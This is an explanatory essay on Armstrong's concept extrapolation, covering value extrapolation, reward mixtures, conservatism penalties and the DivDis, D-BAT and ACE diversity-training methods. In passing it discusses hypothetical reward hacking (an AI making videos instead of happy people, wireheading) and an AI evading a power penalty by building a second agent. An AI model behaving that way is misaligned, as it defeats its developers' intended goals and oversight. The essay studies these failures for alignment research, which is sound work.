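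The concept of temperature can carry over into a new model in several ways. A metal bench and a wooden bench left outside all night have the same physical temperature, but the metal one feels colder. A system meant to keep benches warm could aim for a thermometer reading or for the comfort of the people who sit on them. Both aims extend the old concept, and whoever set the goal can probably say which one they meant.

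There is no settled way to extend the concepts of honour and happiness to a new model. The happy people we know usually have friends, some freedom, a sense of identity and a continuous stream of experience, but a powerful AI might create beings with only some of these. Armstrong thinks there is no answer yet to whether a being without continuous experience could be happy, and that people will have to choose one. Some answers would still be clearly wrong, such as counting a statue of a happy person as happy.

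Armstrong's favourite evidence that values can be extended well is the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women. He also said on AXRP that legal equality grew out of many inconsistent instincts about fairness, and that people might have built a different concept from them. This weakens the example somewhat. We judge the result with values that the process produced, so our approval is poor evidence that no other extension would have been as good.

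The result can also depend on the order in which someone encounters new examples. *What is a definition, how can it be extrapolated?* describes someone who has seen only small black dogs and then encounters wolves and Saint Bernards. They might extend "dog" to all of these, get used to the wider meaning, and still group dogs and wolves together when they later see every other animal. Someone who went straight from the small black dogs to the full range of animals would probably arrive at the ordinary concept. A similar problem arose in the factory because the system lacked a feature for shape, but here the order matters even though the person can see everything relevant. Keeping the original examples and extending from them each time would help, as it did in the factory.

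### Missing information and unsettled values

Armstrong's 2020 post distinguishes between preferences that people have but haven't fully expressed and preferences that are not yet defined. Suppose a robot has to put one Lego block on top of another and flips the block over instead. Everyone can see that this is wrong, so a few more labelled examples would help. Franklin and colleagues mention a classifier for collapsed lungs that had learned to recognise chest drains instead. Chest drains treat collapsed lungs, so the classifier was finding patients whom doctors had already diagnosed. The doctors knew what they wanted the classifier to detect, and X-rays of untreated patients would have shown this.

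More feedback helps much less when people have no settled view. Armstrong imagines that someone genetically engineers people who strongly want to be slaves but don't enjoy it. If an AI has learned to respect people's wishes and to promote their happiness, those two goals would conflict here, and most of us have never had to rank them in such a case. We would still answer if the AI asked. But Armstrong observes that our sense of fairness can favour almost any behaviour, depending on how one tells the story, so further answers might depend more on the wording of the questions than on our values.

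A system could reword the questions it asks people and change their order to get some idea of whether it lacks information or people are making up their minds as they go along. Answers that changed would suggest the second, and it might then be better to avoid the situation. Armstrong thinks some hard cases never need an answer because we can decide not to create them.

People's settled views may also differ. Readers of *Why I'm co-founding Aligned AI* asked whose way of extrapolating values the company would use, and were told that it would look for a method acceptable to one person and generalise from there. Another reader pointed to impossibility theorems about combining preferences. Armstrong replied that in practice one can put everyone's utilities on a reasonable scale and add them up. That may work, but choosing the scale means deciding how much each person's wishes count.

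### Asking a person

The simplest response to conflicting candidates is to ask someone. Human attention is limited, and in a 2020 post Armstrong recommends saving it for when a reward splinters. A classifier that had found both "collapsed lung" and "chest drain" could resolve the conflict with one question.

Armstrong nevertheless calls this a stopgap for current systems and told AXRP that it will ultimately not work. One reader of his posts explained why it is difficult with more advanced systems. An image classifier can show people the pictures on which its candidates disagree, but a future AI might find that two very abstract concepts no longer coincide, and nobody knows how to write a program that turns this into a question a person can understand. If the AI writes the question itself, people have to trust that it is motivated to ask honestly, when the question was supposed to help them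 check its motives.

### Averages, minimums and logarithms

A system can also act before it knows which candidate is right. Take an AI that has learned from videos of happy people. One candidate reward, $R_1$, counts happy people, and the other, $R_2$, counts videos of happy people. Suppose the AI has three plans:

| Plan | $R_1$ (people) | $R_2$ (videos) | Average | Minimum | $\ln R_1+\ln R_2$ |
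|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only videos | 0 | 100 | 50 | 0 | $-\infty$ |
| Mostly people | 40 | 10 | 25 | 10 | 5.99 |
| Both | 30 | 40 | 35 | 30 | 7.09 |

The average favours making only videos, because videos take few resources to make and a large score on one candidate makes up for zero on the other. The minimum favours producing both videos and happy people, because it values each plan at its lower score. Inverse reward design, an earlier method, uses the minimum over all the rewards that fit the training data. Armstrong has suggested adding the logarithms of the scores, which gives diminishing returns on each candidate and also favours producing both here. The resulting world has many unnecessary videos but also many happy people.

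Which option has the highest average or minimum depends on the units. If each video counted for a tenth as much, "mostly people" would have the highest average, with 20.5 against 17 for "both". If each video counted ten times as much, "mostly people" would have the highest minimum, with 40 against 30. Changing the units adds the same amount to every sum of logarithms, so the option with the highest sum stays the same. But logarithms require positive scores, and someone has to decide what counts as zero.

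Mixtures work best when the candidates are compatible. In Armstrong's example, a system could pursue both human flourishing and making paperclips. It could not do the same with happiness and suffering. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Armstrong for AXRP, raised this problem using the example of a bank balance. One candidate rewards a high balance. The other rewards a high balance until the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record that keeps growing, reaches a certain length, and a low balance after that. Both fit all the evidence so far, but once the blockchain reaches that length, one candidate is $R$ and the other is $-R$.

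If the reversal has weight $w$, the weighted average is

$$(1-w)R+w(-R)=(1-2w)R.$$

Maximizing the average therefore leads to the same plans as maximizing $R$ as long as $w$ is below one half, and gives no basis for choosing between plans when $w$ is exactly one half. The minimum is $-|R|$, which is highest when $R$ is zero, so a cautious system that maximizes it would do nothing useful with the account, however small the reversal's weight.

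Armstrong replied that the conservative mixture was a placeholder and that strange candidates tend to cancel out. For instance, someone might suddenly stop valuing human life, but might equally start valuing it twice as much, and the average of $0$ and $2R$ is $R$. Filan answered that the average of $R$ and $-R$ is zero, and asked what in the program would make it choose the right pairs. Armstrong appealed to a prior, the weights candidates have before any evidence. He argued that reversals should get little weight because they are complex and no other human value behaves like this. That judgement is sensible, but it is the same one that makes "green" more natural than "grue", and the mixture cannot supply it.

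### Keeping background features the same

Training data say little about features that never vary. If a system learns to tell happy people from sad ones, everyone in the data is human, so the reward gives it no reason not to replace them with smiling robots. Armstrong proposed a second reward for situations that resemble the training environment:

$$R_M(e)=\log Q(e),$$

where $Q(e)$ is the probability that the original model gives to environment $e$. With natural logarithms, an environment with a probability of 0.1 scores about −2.3, and one with a probability of one in a million scores about −13.8.

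One way to combine the two is $R_\tau+\alpha R_M$, where $R_\tau$ is the reward from training and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a room of happy people has a reward of 10 and a probability of 0.1, while a room of smiling robots has a reward of 12 and a probability of one in a million. With $\alpha=1$, the people score 7.7 and the robots −1.8. With $\alpha=0.1$, the people score about 9.8 and the robots about 10.6, so the system builds robots. Armstrong also suggested multiplying $R_M$ by the gap between $R_\tau$ and its maximum, but then the penalty vanishes whenever $R_\tau$ is at its maximum, however improbable the environment.

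Probabilities also shrink as descriptions become more detailed, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Armstrong therefore suggested grouping similar environments together and setting a lower limit on $R_M$.

He still considered the proposal "almost certainly too restrictive to be of use". If time is a feature, everything after training is improbable, and the system gets a penalty for acting on any later date. It would also get a penalty for people who lack a feature that everyone in the training data shared. To address this, he suggested adding examples of what should not happen, such as robots in place of people, and letting chosen features vary freely. A medical AI might be allowed to treat digestion as separate from brain activity, so that it could protect a patient's brain even if digestion had failed.

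Someone has to write the list of exceptions. Armstrong gives the example of a self-driving car that learns from successful trips to the airport. On every trip the passengers survive and the car is yellow, so the data give no reason to value survival above colour. A programmer who exempts colour but not survival is supplying the human values that the method was meant to preserve.

### Preferences about preferences

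People also have views about how their values should develop, which philosophers call meta-preferences. Most people would object if told that their concern for others would reverse when a blockchain reached a certain length. Armstrong wants the extrapolation to include such objections. On the AXRP podcast, he described a program that scores each candidate on simplicity, the absence of sudden reversals and agreement with people's estimated meta-preferences, then looks for the best overall score.

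This is a better answer to Filan than simplicity alone, because it uses evidence about people. But Armstrong acknowledged that a person's values cannot be inferred from their behaviour without further assumptions, as his earlier work had shown. Meta-preferences also rely on concepts that people formed in familiar situations, so "Develop your values through honest reflection" may become as unclear as "happiness" once an AI can predict which arguments will persuade someone. Armstrong did not know whether it would be better to extend ordinary preferences first and then fit them to the meta-preferences, or to start with the meta-preferences.

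### From videos of happy people to happy people

All these responses require the intended goal to be among the candidates. Armstrong conjectures that it might be, using the example of an AI trained on videos of happy people. "Make videos like these" will always fit the training data best. But the videos came from real people whose expressions, behaviour and hormones are correlated, and an AI with a good model of the world would already represent those patterns. "Make real people happy" should therefore be a fairly simple second hypothesis, far simpler than one about stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. If so, developers could define human happiness largely by giving examples.

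Armstrong told AXRP that this was his strong belief and added, "I have not proven this result." He also hoped to find a formula for wireheading, in which a system controls the measurement of its reward and neglects what the measurement is supposed to track. The formula would rule out the video hypothesis without a theory of happiness. He put the chance that such a formula exists at 40%.

One reader objected that a detailed world model allows exponentially many hypotheses, so the share that involves real happiness could be tiny. Another replied that the good hypothesis also has exponentially many variants. The objection holds if most of the added details matter to happiness, because then the acceptable fraction of variants shrinks. If most are irrelevant, the fraction can stay the same. The answer depends on which details matter to people and how the system weighs its hypotheses, so counting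 hypotheses cannot settle it.

### The argument that extrapolation is central

Armstrong told AXRP that he sees concept extrapolation as "the very center" of alignment. His argument that it is necessary runs roughly as follows:

1. A powerful AI cannot avoid affecting the world, so it must distinguish acceptable effects from harmful ones.
2. That distinction depends on human values. An AI's work might shift enough mass to alter the planets' orbits in a billion years. By a purely physical measure, killing everyone on Earth would be a small effect in comparison.
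3. People have defined their values only for familiar situations, and no training set covers all the others.
4. As an AI becomes more capable, its world model changes and it can create unfamiliar situations.
5. A safe AI must therefore extend human values beyond its training.

On the fourth step, Armstrong cites the "sharp left turn" from Soares's *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). This is the worry that an AI's abilities may at some point carry over to new situations much more easily than its goals do.

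Critics on the Alignment Forum mostly accepted that a safe AI needs some knowledge of human values, but doubted that it needs to extend all of them. A good personal assistant can be useful without a complete theory of the employer's happiness. It avoids anything the employer might object to, asks when unsure and otherwise does nothing. Armstrong asked what such an AI should do if its actions would determine which of two new AI designs people deployed, and both designs would lead to situations unlike any seen before. One critic answered that it should explain the options and let people decide.

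That answer removes much of the burden, but the assistant still needs to know what counts as an objection, or as manipulating the employer, in situations nobody has faced before. Armstrong describes corrigibility, an AI's willingness to accept correction, as an extension of the concept of a well-intentioned assistant. The argument therefore supports the conclusion that a safe AI must extend at least a few concepts reliably. It gives less reason to think researchers must start with all of human values.

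The claim that extrapolation is also almost sufficient is weaker. Armstrong argues that other safety methods would work if an AI could extend the concepts behind them. One method penalises an AI for gaining power, using a formula that measures its ability to achieve various goals. Armstrong found a case in which the AI could evade the penalty by building a second agent. An AI that understood the intended concept of power would recognise the trick, but it would also have to want to avoid it. As one critic pointed out, working out what an AI should want and getting it to want that are largely separate technical problems.

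This gap has recently become more important. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026) recalls that in 2019 leading researchers were debating whether AI would ever understand human values, whereas some now think that most alignment work is done. Today's language models can discuss happiness and its difficult cases at length, so a sensible candidate is probably easier to generate than it seemed in 2022. But a system's motives may not follow that candidate. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* treats getting motives to generalise safely to unfamiliar inputs as an open challenge, even for AIs that are not pretending to share their developers' goals. It adds that the less human-like those motives are, the harder it is for people to predict how they will apply.

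### Whether a safe extension exists

Armstrong's formalism does not guarantee that a concept has a unique or safe extension. He told AXRP that the formalism is so general that he can easily construct toy worlds in which extrapolation succeeds and others in which it fails. It succeeds when the world's basic laws contain the concept and people's earlier versions were approximations of it. It fails when there are too many options and a wrong choice would do too much harm. Human values did not develop as approximations of a single formula, so the success of extrapolation in physics is a poor guide to whether it will work for them.

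Armstrong does not see this as a reason for despair. If there is no true set of human values, an AI does not have to find it and only has to reach one of many acceptable extensions. He also argues that all the judgements people would make about realistic situations contain a finite amount of information. But a finite record can still have good and bad extensions, and we cannot tell them apart by knowing its size.

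Humans' past success at extending their values is also limited evidence. A reader of *Why I'm co-founding Aligned AI* observed that people extend their values while surrounded by others of similar power, who can reward cooperation and stop those who go badly wrong. A very powerful AI might have no such peers. Armstrong replied that he gave the human example little weight except as something to investigate, and that researchers might be able to reproduce the social conditions if they turned out to matter. He thinks the way to find out how hard extrapolation is will mainly be through experiments.

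## Learning rules that agree in training and differ afterwards

Armstrong needed a version of concept extrapolation that a program could attempt, so that he could find out by experiment how hard it is. Daniels and colleagues define one for classifiers. A developer has labelled source data, such as the original captioned faces, and unlabelled target data, which include faces with the wrong caption. The task is to train a classifier that labels the target pictures as the developer would.

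### One classifier for each concept

Let $p_S(x,y)$ be the distribution of source pictures $x$ with their labels $y$, and let $p_T(x)$ be the distribution of target pictures. The intended concept $C$ gives every picture a label of 0 or 1, and on the source data it always matches $y$. If $\hat y(x)$ is the classifier's label for picture $x$, its error on the target data is

$$\epsilon_T=P_{x\sim p_T}\big[\hat y(x)\ne C(x)\big].$$

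The developer can't calculate this error because the target pictures have no labels, and a perfect score on the source data doesn't mean the error is low.

Since these data alone cannot identify the intended concept, Daniels and colleagues set an intermediate goal they call *diverse generalization*. If the concepts $C_1,\dots,C_F$ all match the source labels, the aim is to train $F$ classifiers that each reproduce a different concept on the target data. The order of the classifiers doesn't matter, so one for the word and one for the smile would be a full success, even though the developer doesn't yet know which is which.

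The *mix rate* $r$ is the share of target data on which the concepts disagree. If 1,000 target faces include 60 unsmiling ones marked "happy" and 40 smiling ones marked "sad", the mix rate is 0.1. The separate rates for the two directions of disagreement, here 0.06 and 0.04, also matter.

This set-up is a much simpler version of Armstrong's formalism. The source pictures are the old environments, and every classifier that labels them perfectly is a refactoring of the old labels. But the paper contains no definition of a natural refactoring, so the training method and the network's own tendencies have to determine which refactorings count as natural.

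### Why ordinary training finds one rule

Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization, adjusts a network to reduce its average loss on the labelled data. The loss on a picture is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the correct label. Any rule that fits the labels will bring the loss close to zero, and the network tends to learn the easiest one first.

A common test uses pictures that join a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle. In the source data, zeros always come with cars and ones with trucks. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Agree to Disagree* that the brightness of the middle pixels is enough to tell a zero from a one, because a zero has a hole there. Telling a car from a truck is much harder. Once the network has learned the digits well enough to give the correct label a probability of 0.99, the loss on a picture is only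 about 0.01, so very little training signal remains to teach it about vehicles.

This tendency to favor easy rules is called *simplicity bias*. Training several networks from different random starting points doesn't remove it, since they all share the same tendency. When two features are about equally easy to learn, ordinary training may produce a network that uses a blend of them. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, trained networks on three-dimensional points where each coordinate alone predicted the label. Networks trained independently relied on a roughly equal mixture of all three coordinates. A blend fits the source data perfectly but follows neither concept consistently where the concepts conflict.

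Which rules are easy to learn also depends on the network. In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) built a training set of small photographs that several rules fitted perfectly. They chose the rules so that a plain, fully connected network would favour one and a network designed for images would favour another. The choice of network therefore raises the same problem here that the choice of vocabulary raised for Armstrong's natural refactorings.

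### Generating candidates and choosing one

Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, has two stages, *diversify* and *disambiguate*. In the first, they train several classifiers that all fit the source labels but make different predictions on the target data. In the second, they use extra information to select one.

The classifiers share a network that converts a picture into a list of numbers. Each classifier has its own final layer, or *head*, that turns those numbers into probabilities. Training minimises the sum of the heads' ordinary losses on the source data plus a weight $\lambda$ times a diversity loss on the target data. The target pictures need no labels, because the diversity loss only compares the heads with each other.

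To choose a head, a program can rank the target pictures by how much the heads' answers differ, and a person can then label the top few. If one head follows the word and the other follows the smile, a single label on an unsmiling face marked "happy" is enough to choose between them. Imperfect heads require more labels. Suppose that on pictures where the heads' answers differ, the head closest to the intended concept is right 90% of the time. One label then selects it with probability 0.9, and a majority over three labels selects it with probability $0.9^3+3\times0.9^2\times0.1\approx0.97$. Lee and colleagues normally used 16 labels.

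Labelling random target pictures is simpler but wastes labels when the mix rate is low. At a mix rate of 0.1, there is a 35% chance that ten random pictures include none on which the concepts disagree. A third option, which needs no target labels, is to use software to highlight the parts of a source picture that most influenced each head. If one head depends on the digit and the other on the vehicle, someone who knows from outside the data that the labels were about vehicles can choose the correct head.

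Benoit and colleagues consider the first stage more important, because labelling in the second can't select a rule that isn't among the candidates. Armstrong likewise thinks that generating the right candidate is the bigger challenge. The developer can also skip choosing a rule and treat disagreement between the heads as a warning that a picture is ambiguous.

### D-BAT: disagree on every target picture

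Pagliardini and colleagues call their method D-BAT, short for "Diversity-By-disAgreement Training". Suppose that for one target picture, the first classifier gives class 1 a probability of $p$ and the second gives it $q$. If each picked its answer at random with these probabilities, they would disagree with probability $p(1-q)+(1-p)q$. The D-BAT loss is

$$-\ln\big[p(1-q)+(1-p)q\big].$$

With $p=0.9$ and $q=0.2$, the probability of disagreement is $0.72+0.02=0.74$, and the loss is about 0.30. If both classifiers gave 0.9, the probability of disagreement would be only 0.18 and the loss would be about 1.71. The loss has no upper limit, so it becomes very large when two classifiers agree with near certainty on a target picture.

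D-BAT trains the classifiers one after the other. The first gets ordinary training and usually learns the simplest rule. The second must fit the source labels while disagreeing with the first on the target data. Pagliardini and colleagues found that training both at once was unstable and could result in neither learning the simplest rule, which may be the intended one.

They prove that the method works in a case with two features. In the captioned faces example, suppose that the first classifier classifies by the word and the target data consist only of mismatched pictures. The second classifier must give the opposite answer on these, so it must give 0 to an unsmiling face marked "happy" and 1 to a smiling face marked "sad". The source labels also require 1 for smiling "happy" faces and 0 for unsmiling "sad" ones. The only rule that meets all four requirements is to classify by the smile.

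Domain adaptation theory, which studies how well a model trained on one distribution works on another, also gives a reason for using the method. If the intended rule fits the source labels, the first classifier's error rate on the target pictures can't exceed its greatest disagreement with any rule that fits those labels. The second classifier is meant to find the rule that disagrees most. If it succeeds and the two classifiers disagree on 30% of the target pictures, the first is wrong on at most 30% of them.

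### DivDis: make the answers independent

Lee and colleagues thought disagreement was the wrong thing to maximise. A classifier and its exact opposite disagree on everything while relying on the same feature. They instead make the heads' answers statistically independent, so that knowing one head's answer on a target picture doesn't help anyone predict the other's. The diversity loss is the *mutual information* between the two answers $a$ and $b$,

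$$\sum_{a,b}P(a,b)\,\ln\frac{P(a,b)}{P_1(a)\,P_2(b)},$$

where $P(a,b)$ is how often the heads give that pair of answers across the target data, and $P_1$ and $P_2$ are how often each head gives its answer overall. The loss is zero when the answers are independent and positive otherwise.

Suppose there are four target faces, one for each combination of smile and word. If one head classifies by the word and the other by the smile, each pair of answers occurs once, so the answers are independent and the loss is 0. If both heads classify by the word, or if the second always gives the opposite answer to the first, the loss is $\ln2\approx0.69$.

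The formula uses averages over many pictures, so it can't be applied to one picture alone. For the single picture with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, $P(a,b)$ is $P_1(a)P_2(b)$ and the loss is zero. Pagliardini and colleagues count this as a practical drawback compared with D-BAT, whose loss is a sum over separate pictures and works on small batches.

A head that gives the same answer to every target picture is trivially independent of any other head. To discourage this, DivDis has an optional second term that penalises a head if its overall share of each answer differs from an expected share, such as the one in the source data. But if two heads both give a probability of 0.5 to every target picture, their answers are independent and evenly balanced, so both terms can be zero even though the heads have learned nothing useful about the target data.

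### ACE: disagree on a selected few

Aligned AI's method, ACE, trains its two heads to disagree on only part of the target data. The developer sets a lower limit on the mix rate. With 1,000 target pictures and a limit of 0.1, ACE selects 100 pictures, by default half for each direction of disagreement. It takes the 50 with the highest values of $p(1-q)$, where the heads come closest to answering 1 and 0, and the 50 with the highest values of $(1-p)q$, where they come closest to answering 0 and 1.

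A picture with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 scores 0.72 for the first list and 0.02 for the second. If it makes the first list, training treats 1 as the correct answer for the first head and 0 for the second, which gives a loss of $-\ln0.9-\ln0.8\approx0.33$. The other 900 pictures add nothing to the loss, so the heads can agree on them. After each update, ACE ranks the pictures again. In practice it uses small batches, and under the same assumption it selects three pictures for each list from a batch of 64.

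ACE amplifies small existing differences between the heads. Suppose early in training the first head depends slightly more on the word and the second slightly more on the smile. For an unsmiling face marked "happy", they might give 0.55 and 0.45, which scores $0.55\times0.55\approx0.30$. For a smiling face marked "happy", they might give 0.95 and 0.94, which scores $0.95\times0.06\approx0.06$. ACE therefore selects the mismatched face and pushes the heads further apart on it, which makes other mismatched faces easier to find. The number of selected pictures starts at zero and rises steadily, so the heads can begin with the clearest cases.

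Requiring a head to answer confidently, with probabilities near 0 or 1 for the selected pictures, also moves the boundary between its two classes away from those pictures and into regions with few pictures. Daniels and colleagues expect this to favour human concepts over blends because they assume that human concepts also divide the world where there are few examples. The assumption is plausible here, since faces are usually either clearly smiling or clearly not, but it would be less plausible for a concept like "tall", since there is no gap in height between tall and short people.

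The default version works poorly when one direction of disagreement is much more common than the other. In one set of celebrity photographs that Daniels and colleagues used, the concepts disagreed in half the target pictures, with 49% of all target pictures in one direction and only 1% in the other. Out of 1,000 pictures, an even split would select 250 for each direction, but only 10 of the rarer kind would exist, so the model would be trained towards the wrong answers on the other 240. For such data, they used a variant that selects the pictures with the highest scores regardless of direction.

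The default version also becomes impractical with many concepts. Three heads can give six non-unanimous combinations of answers, and ten can give 1,022. Dividing 100 pictures among 1,022 combinations leaves less than one for each, which ACE rounds down to zero. DivDis and D-BAT compare heads in pairs, and ten heads form only 45 pairs.

### What each loss assumes about the mix rate

DivDis works best if the intended and unintended concepts are independent in the target data, while D-BAT works best if they always disagree there. ACE needs only a lower limit on how often they disagree. Daniels and colleagues make this precise with the idea of a *proper* loss, under which no set of classifiers can score better than the correct one.

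Suppose two heads have learned the right concepts and give each correct answer a probability of 0.99. Suppose also that each concept splits the target pictures evenly between the two classes, and that the concepts disagree equally often in each direction. The diversity losses are then as follows, where lower is better. The scales differ, so only values in the same row are comparable.

| Loss for the correct pair of heads | Mix rate 0.1 | Mix rate 0.5 | Mix rate 1 |
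|---|---|---|---|
| DivDis | 0.33 | 0 | 0.60 |
| D-BAT | 3.53 | 1.97 | 0.02 |
| ACE, assuming at least 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| ACE, assuming at least 0.5 | 7.39 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

As the heads become more certain, the values of 0.02 and 0.04 all approach zero. D-BAT's other two values grow without limit, because the correct heads agree on some target pictures and the loss penalizes that agreement.

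The ideal mix rate for DivDis is 0.5 only when the classes are balanced. If $P_1(1)$ and $P_2(1)$ are the shares of target pictures that belong to class 1 under each concept, independent concepts disagree at the rate

$$r^*=P_1(1)\,P_2(0)+P_1(0)\,P_2(1).$$

If 10% of the target faces smile and, independently, 10% have the word "happy", the fraction with exactly one of the two features is $0.1\times0.9+0.9\times0.1=0.18$. A developer would have to collect target data with exactly that fraction for the correct heads to have a DivDis loss of zero.

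ACE's loss is proper if the assumed rate of disagreement in each direction is no higher than the true rate. If there are at least as many real disagreements as pictures ACE selects, the correct heads rank the real disagreements first, and their answers on those pictures are the ones ACE trains towards. If ACE selects more pictures than there are real disagreements, the correct heads must agree on some of the selected pictures, and the loss on those cannot be zero.

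A proper loss doesn't guarantee a good result, because wrong heads may score equally well. Setting the assumed mix rate to zero makes ACE's loss proper for any data, but reduces ACE to ordinary training. A rate that is too low has a milder form of this weakness. If 500 of 1,000 pictures contain a real disagreement and the rate is set for only 100, the heads can reach a loss of zero by separating 100 of them and treating the other 400 arbitrarily. Setting the rate too high does active harm, as the value of 7.39 in the table suggests.

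Developers can also use that jump in the loss to choose the assumed mix rate. They can run ACE with several rates and keep the highest one for which the loss on held-out data remains low. In principle, this requires no target labels. But Daniels and colleagues picked their cut-off for an acceptable loss knowing the true mix rates and test results, and they describe the procedure as ad hoc.

### A two-dimensional example

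Benoit and colleagues use points in a square to show how the wrong mix rate affects DivDis and D-BAT. The labelled points fill the upper left quarter, which is class 0, and the lower right quarter, which is class 1. The intended rule divides the square with a vertical line, and the spurious rule divides it with a horizontal one. Both rules fit the labels but conflict in the other two quarters. For this comparison, Benoit and colleagues used a version of DivDis that, like D-BAT, trains one classifier after the other. The first classifier has already learned the spurious rule, and the second can be any straight line through the centre.

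If the unlabelled points all lie in the two conflicting quarters, the mix rate is 1. D-BAT then finds the vertical line, because that line disagrees with the first classifier on every unlabelled point. DivDis finds a diagonal, because independence requires the second classifier to disagree with the first on only half of the points and agree with the spurious rule on the other half.

If the unlabelled points cover the whole square evenly, the mix rate is 0.5 and the results are reversed. DivDis finds the vertical line, because it disagrees with the horizontal one on exactly half the points. D-BAT finds a classifier that disagrees with the first one on every point but also gets every training label wrong.

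Between these rates, the DivDis line turns gradually from the diagonal to the vertical. At a mix rate of 0.75, the intended rule disagrees with the spurious one on 75% of the unlabelled points, but independence limits the second classifier's disagreement to 50%. It must therefore give the spurious answer on the other 25%, which is a third of the points in the conflicting quarters. The line ends up about 56 degrees from the horizontal.

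The D-BAT result is less secure than the DivDis result. The proof assumes completely certain classifiers, so a single agreement on an unlabelled point carries an infinite penalty. But the usual loss also gives such a classifier an infinite penalty for a mistake on a training point, and the proof needs the first penalty to outweigh the second. Simulations support the result when the weight on disagreement is large. If the second classifier had to fit the training labels exactly, D-BAT would find the vertical line even at a mix rate of 0.5. Every line that fits the labels agrees with the first classifier in the two training quarters, so the two classifiers can disagree only in the conflicting quarters.

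Large networks are more flexible than a straight line. If a network can tell the source pictures from the target ones by some detail such as lighting, it could fit the source labels perfectly and still contradict the first classifier on target pictures of the familiar kind. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge this shortcut. They vary the weight on disagreement from 1 down to one millionth, with lower weights when the target data resemble the source data. Benoit and colleagues tried many weights on the pictures of digits and vehicles and found that none made up for an unsuitable mix rate.

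ACE can also learn shortcuts. Its heads can learn to disagree about some irrelevant feature of the target pictures while still fitting the source labels. The loss can then be low even though neither head has learned the intended concept.

### Why disagreement is not enough

Even a large and varied set of classifiers may not include a good one. Suppose the correct labels for four target pictures are 0000, and seven classifiers label them 0101, 0011, 0110, 1111, 1010, 1100 and 1001. Any two of these classifiers agree on at most two pictures, so the set is as diverse as the methods require. But none gets more than two right, which is no better than guessing.

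Benoit and colleagues generalise this example with a construction from coding theory. For $N$ target pictures, there can be $2N-1$ classifiers that differ from each other on at least half the pictures, none of which beats chance. A network flexible enough to learn any labelling could in principle produce such a set. In practice, two heads are often enough for one to learn the intended rule, so something besides the diversity loss must favour that rule.

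A network tends to learn some rules rather than others because of its design and any earlier training on other pictures. Diversity methods make it less likely to settle on the simplest rule, but they rely on the same kind of tendency to find a sensible second one. If that tendency matches human concepts poorly, requiring more disagreement between the rules won't correct it.

### Which methods came from Armstrong's proposal

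Of these three methods, only ACE builds on model splintering. Daniels and colleagues cite Armstrong's 2020 post and use his term "concept extrapolation" for the problem of reproducing the intended concept on the target data. They do not use his mathematics, so their losses contain neither his map $q$ nor his measure of splintering.

DivDis and D-BAT both appeared in February 2022, the month Aligned AI launched, and neither paper cites Armstrong. Lee and colleagues came to DivDis from *underspecification*, machine-learning researchers' term for cases where many models fit the same data equally well but behave differently elsewhere. Pagliardini and colleagues came to D-BAT from domain-adaptation theory and simplicity bias. Each paper mentions the other as concurrent work, and both were accepted at ICLR 2023, a leading machine-learning conference. The ACE paper also describes the two methods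 as concurrent with its own, although it came out three years after them and could use them for comparison.

Another line of work compares what the classifiers depend on rather than their outputs. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) measures how each classifier's output would respond to small changes in the picture, and trains the classifiers to respond to different changes. This requires no assumption about the mix rate. However, two networks can respond to different changes in individual pixels while using the same visual information, so the method also restricts the changes to ones that occur in natural images. It needs unlabelled pictures too, to learn which changes those are.

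Several groups arrived at such similar methods without Armstrong's theory, which supports his view that the problem is widespread. DivDis and D-BAT did not need his formalism, so the success of these methods is not special evidence for it.

### Does such a learner become more aware?

There is a good case that nothing resembling growing awareness happens here. The possible inputs are all pictures of a certain size, so even before training starts they include an unsmiling face marked "happy". The rules the network could learn are also fixed in advance. Target data change only which of these rules training selects, just as evidence changes the probabilities AIXI assigns to the programs on its list but not the list itself.

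But a definition from Lee and colleagues gives some support to the other side. They treat two rules as equivalent if both give the same answer to every picture in the target data. Under this definition, "follow the smile" and "follow the word" count as one rule until the target data includes at least one mismatched face, such as an unsmiling face marked "happy".

Armstrong's pictures of two handwritten digits can each be divided into four quarters, the left and right halves of each digit. A rule that uses any one quarter is enough to label the source data, and the unlabelled pictures determine which of these four rules remain equivalent.

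| Unlabelled pictures | Rules that still give the same answers |
|---|---|
| Only matching digits | All four |
| A zero above a one | The two top quarters; the two bottom quarters |
| Both digits with the left half of a zero and the right half of a one | The two left quarters; the two right quarters |
| Both kinds of mismatched picture | None |

Armstrong told AXRP that a system's world model can play the same role as the unlabelled pictures do here.

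In awareness theory, this is a refinement, with the learner's rules in place of states of the world. The labels support "some rule that fits the training pictures" as strongly as before, but they don't favour the rule based on the smile over the rule based on the word.

The learner's behaviour changes in a similar way. By the economists' test, which is based on what a person's choices depend on, a classifier that reads only the word counts as unaware of smiles. After diverse training, one of the heads responds to smiles, so the system as a whole no longer counts as unaware of them. The comparison is imperfect, because the shared part of the network may have represented smiles all along without any head using them. Pagliardini and colleagues think that a strong simplicity bias can remove the harder feature from the shared part, in which case training would have to create the representation.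 A network already trained on many other pictures probably has it.

None of these methods can produce an expansion. In the factory with the rubes and bleggs, the intended feature might have been palladium. A rube that contains palladium would look the same in a photograph as one that contains vanadium, so no number of unlabelled photographs could separate "red" from "contains palladium". The factory would need a new sensor, and the developers would have to build a classifier that takes its readings as input.

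## Results on image and text classification

In 2022 Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, turned the captioned faces into a benchmark called HappyFaces. *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* describes three sets of pictures. In the labelled set, the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" always matches the face. The unlabelled set contains all four combinations of face and word, and comes in versions with different mix rates. A third set, for checking results, has equal numbers of each combination. The company kept back a similar set for final tests.

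A program has to produce two classifiers, one for the expression and one for the word. It can use the unlabelled pictures but is given no information about which combination any of them shows. The first score is the lowest mix rate at which both classifiers label more than 90% of the test pictures correctly, and the second is the average accuracy over mix rates from 0 to 30%. Both scores favour programs that need few mismatched pictures. The company eventually wanted a method that could detect the ambiguity from a single picture.

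An average accuracy of 75% means little on this test, because the two classifiers would reach it if both read only the word. They would label every word correctly but only about half of the expressions.

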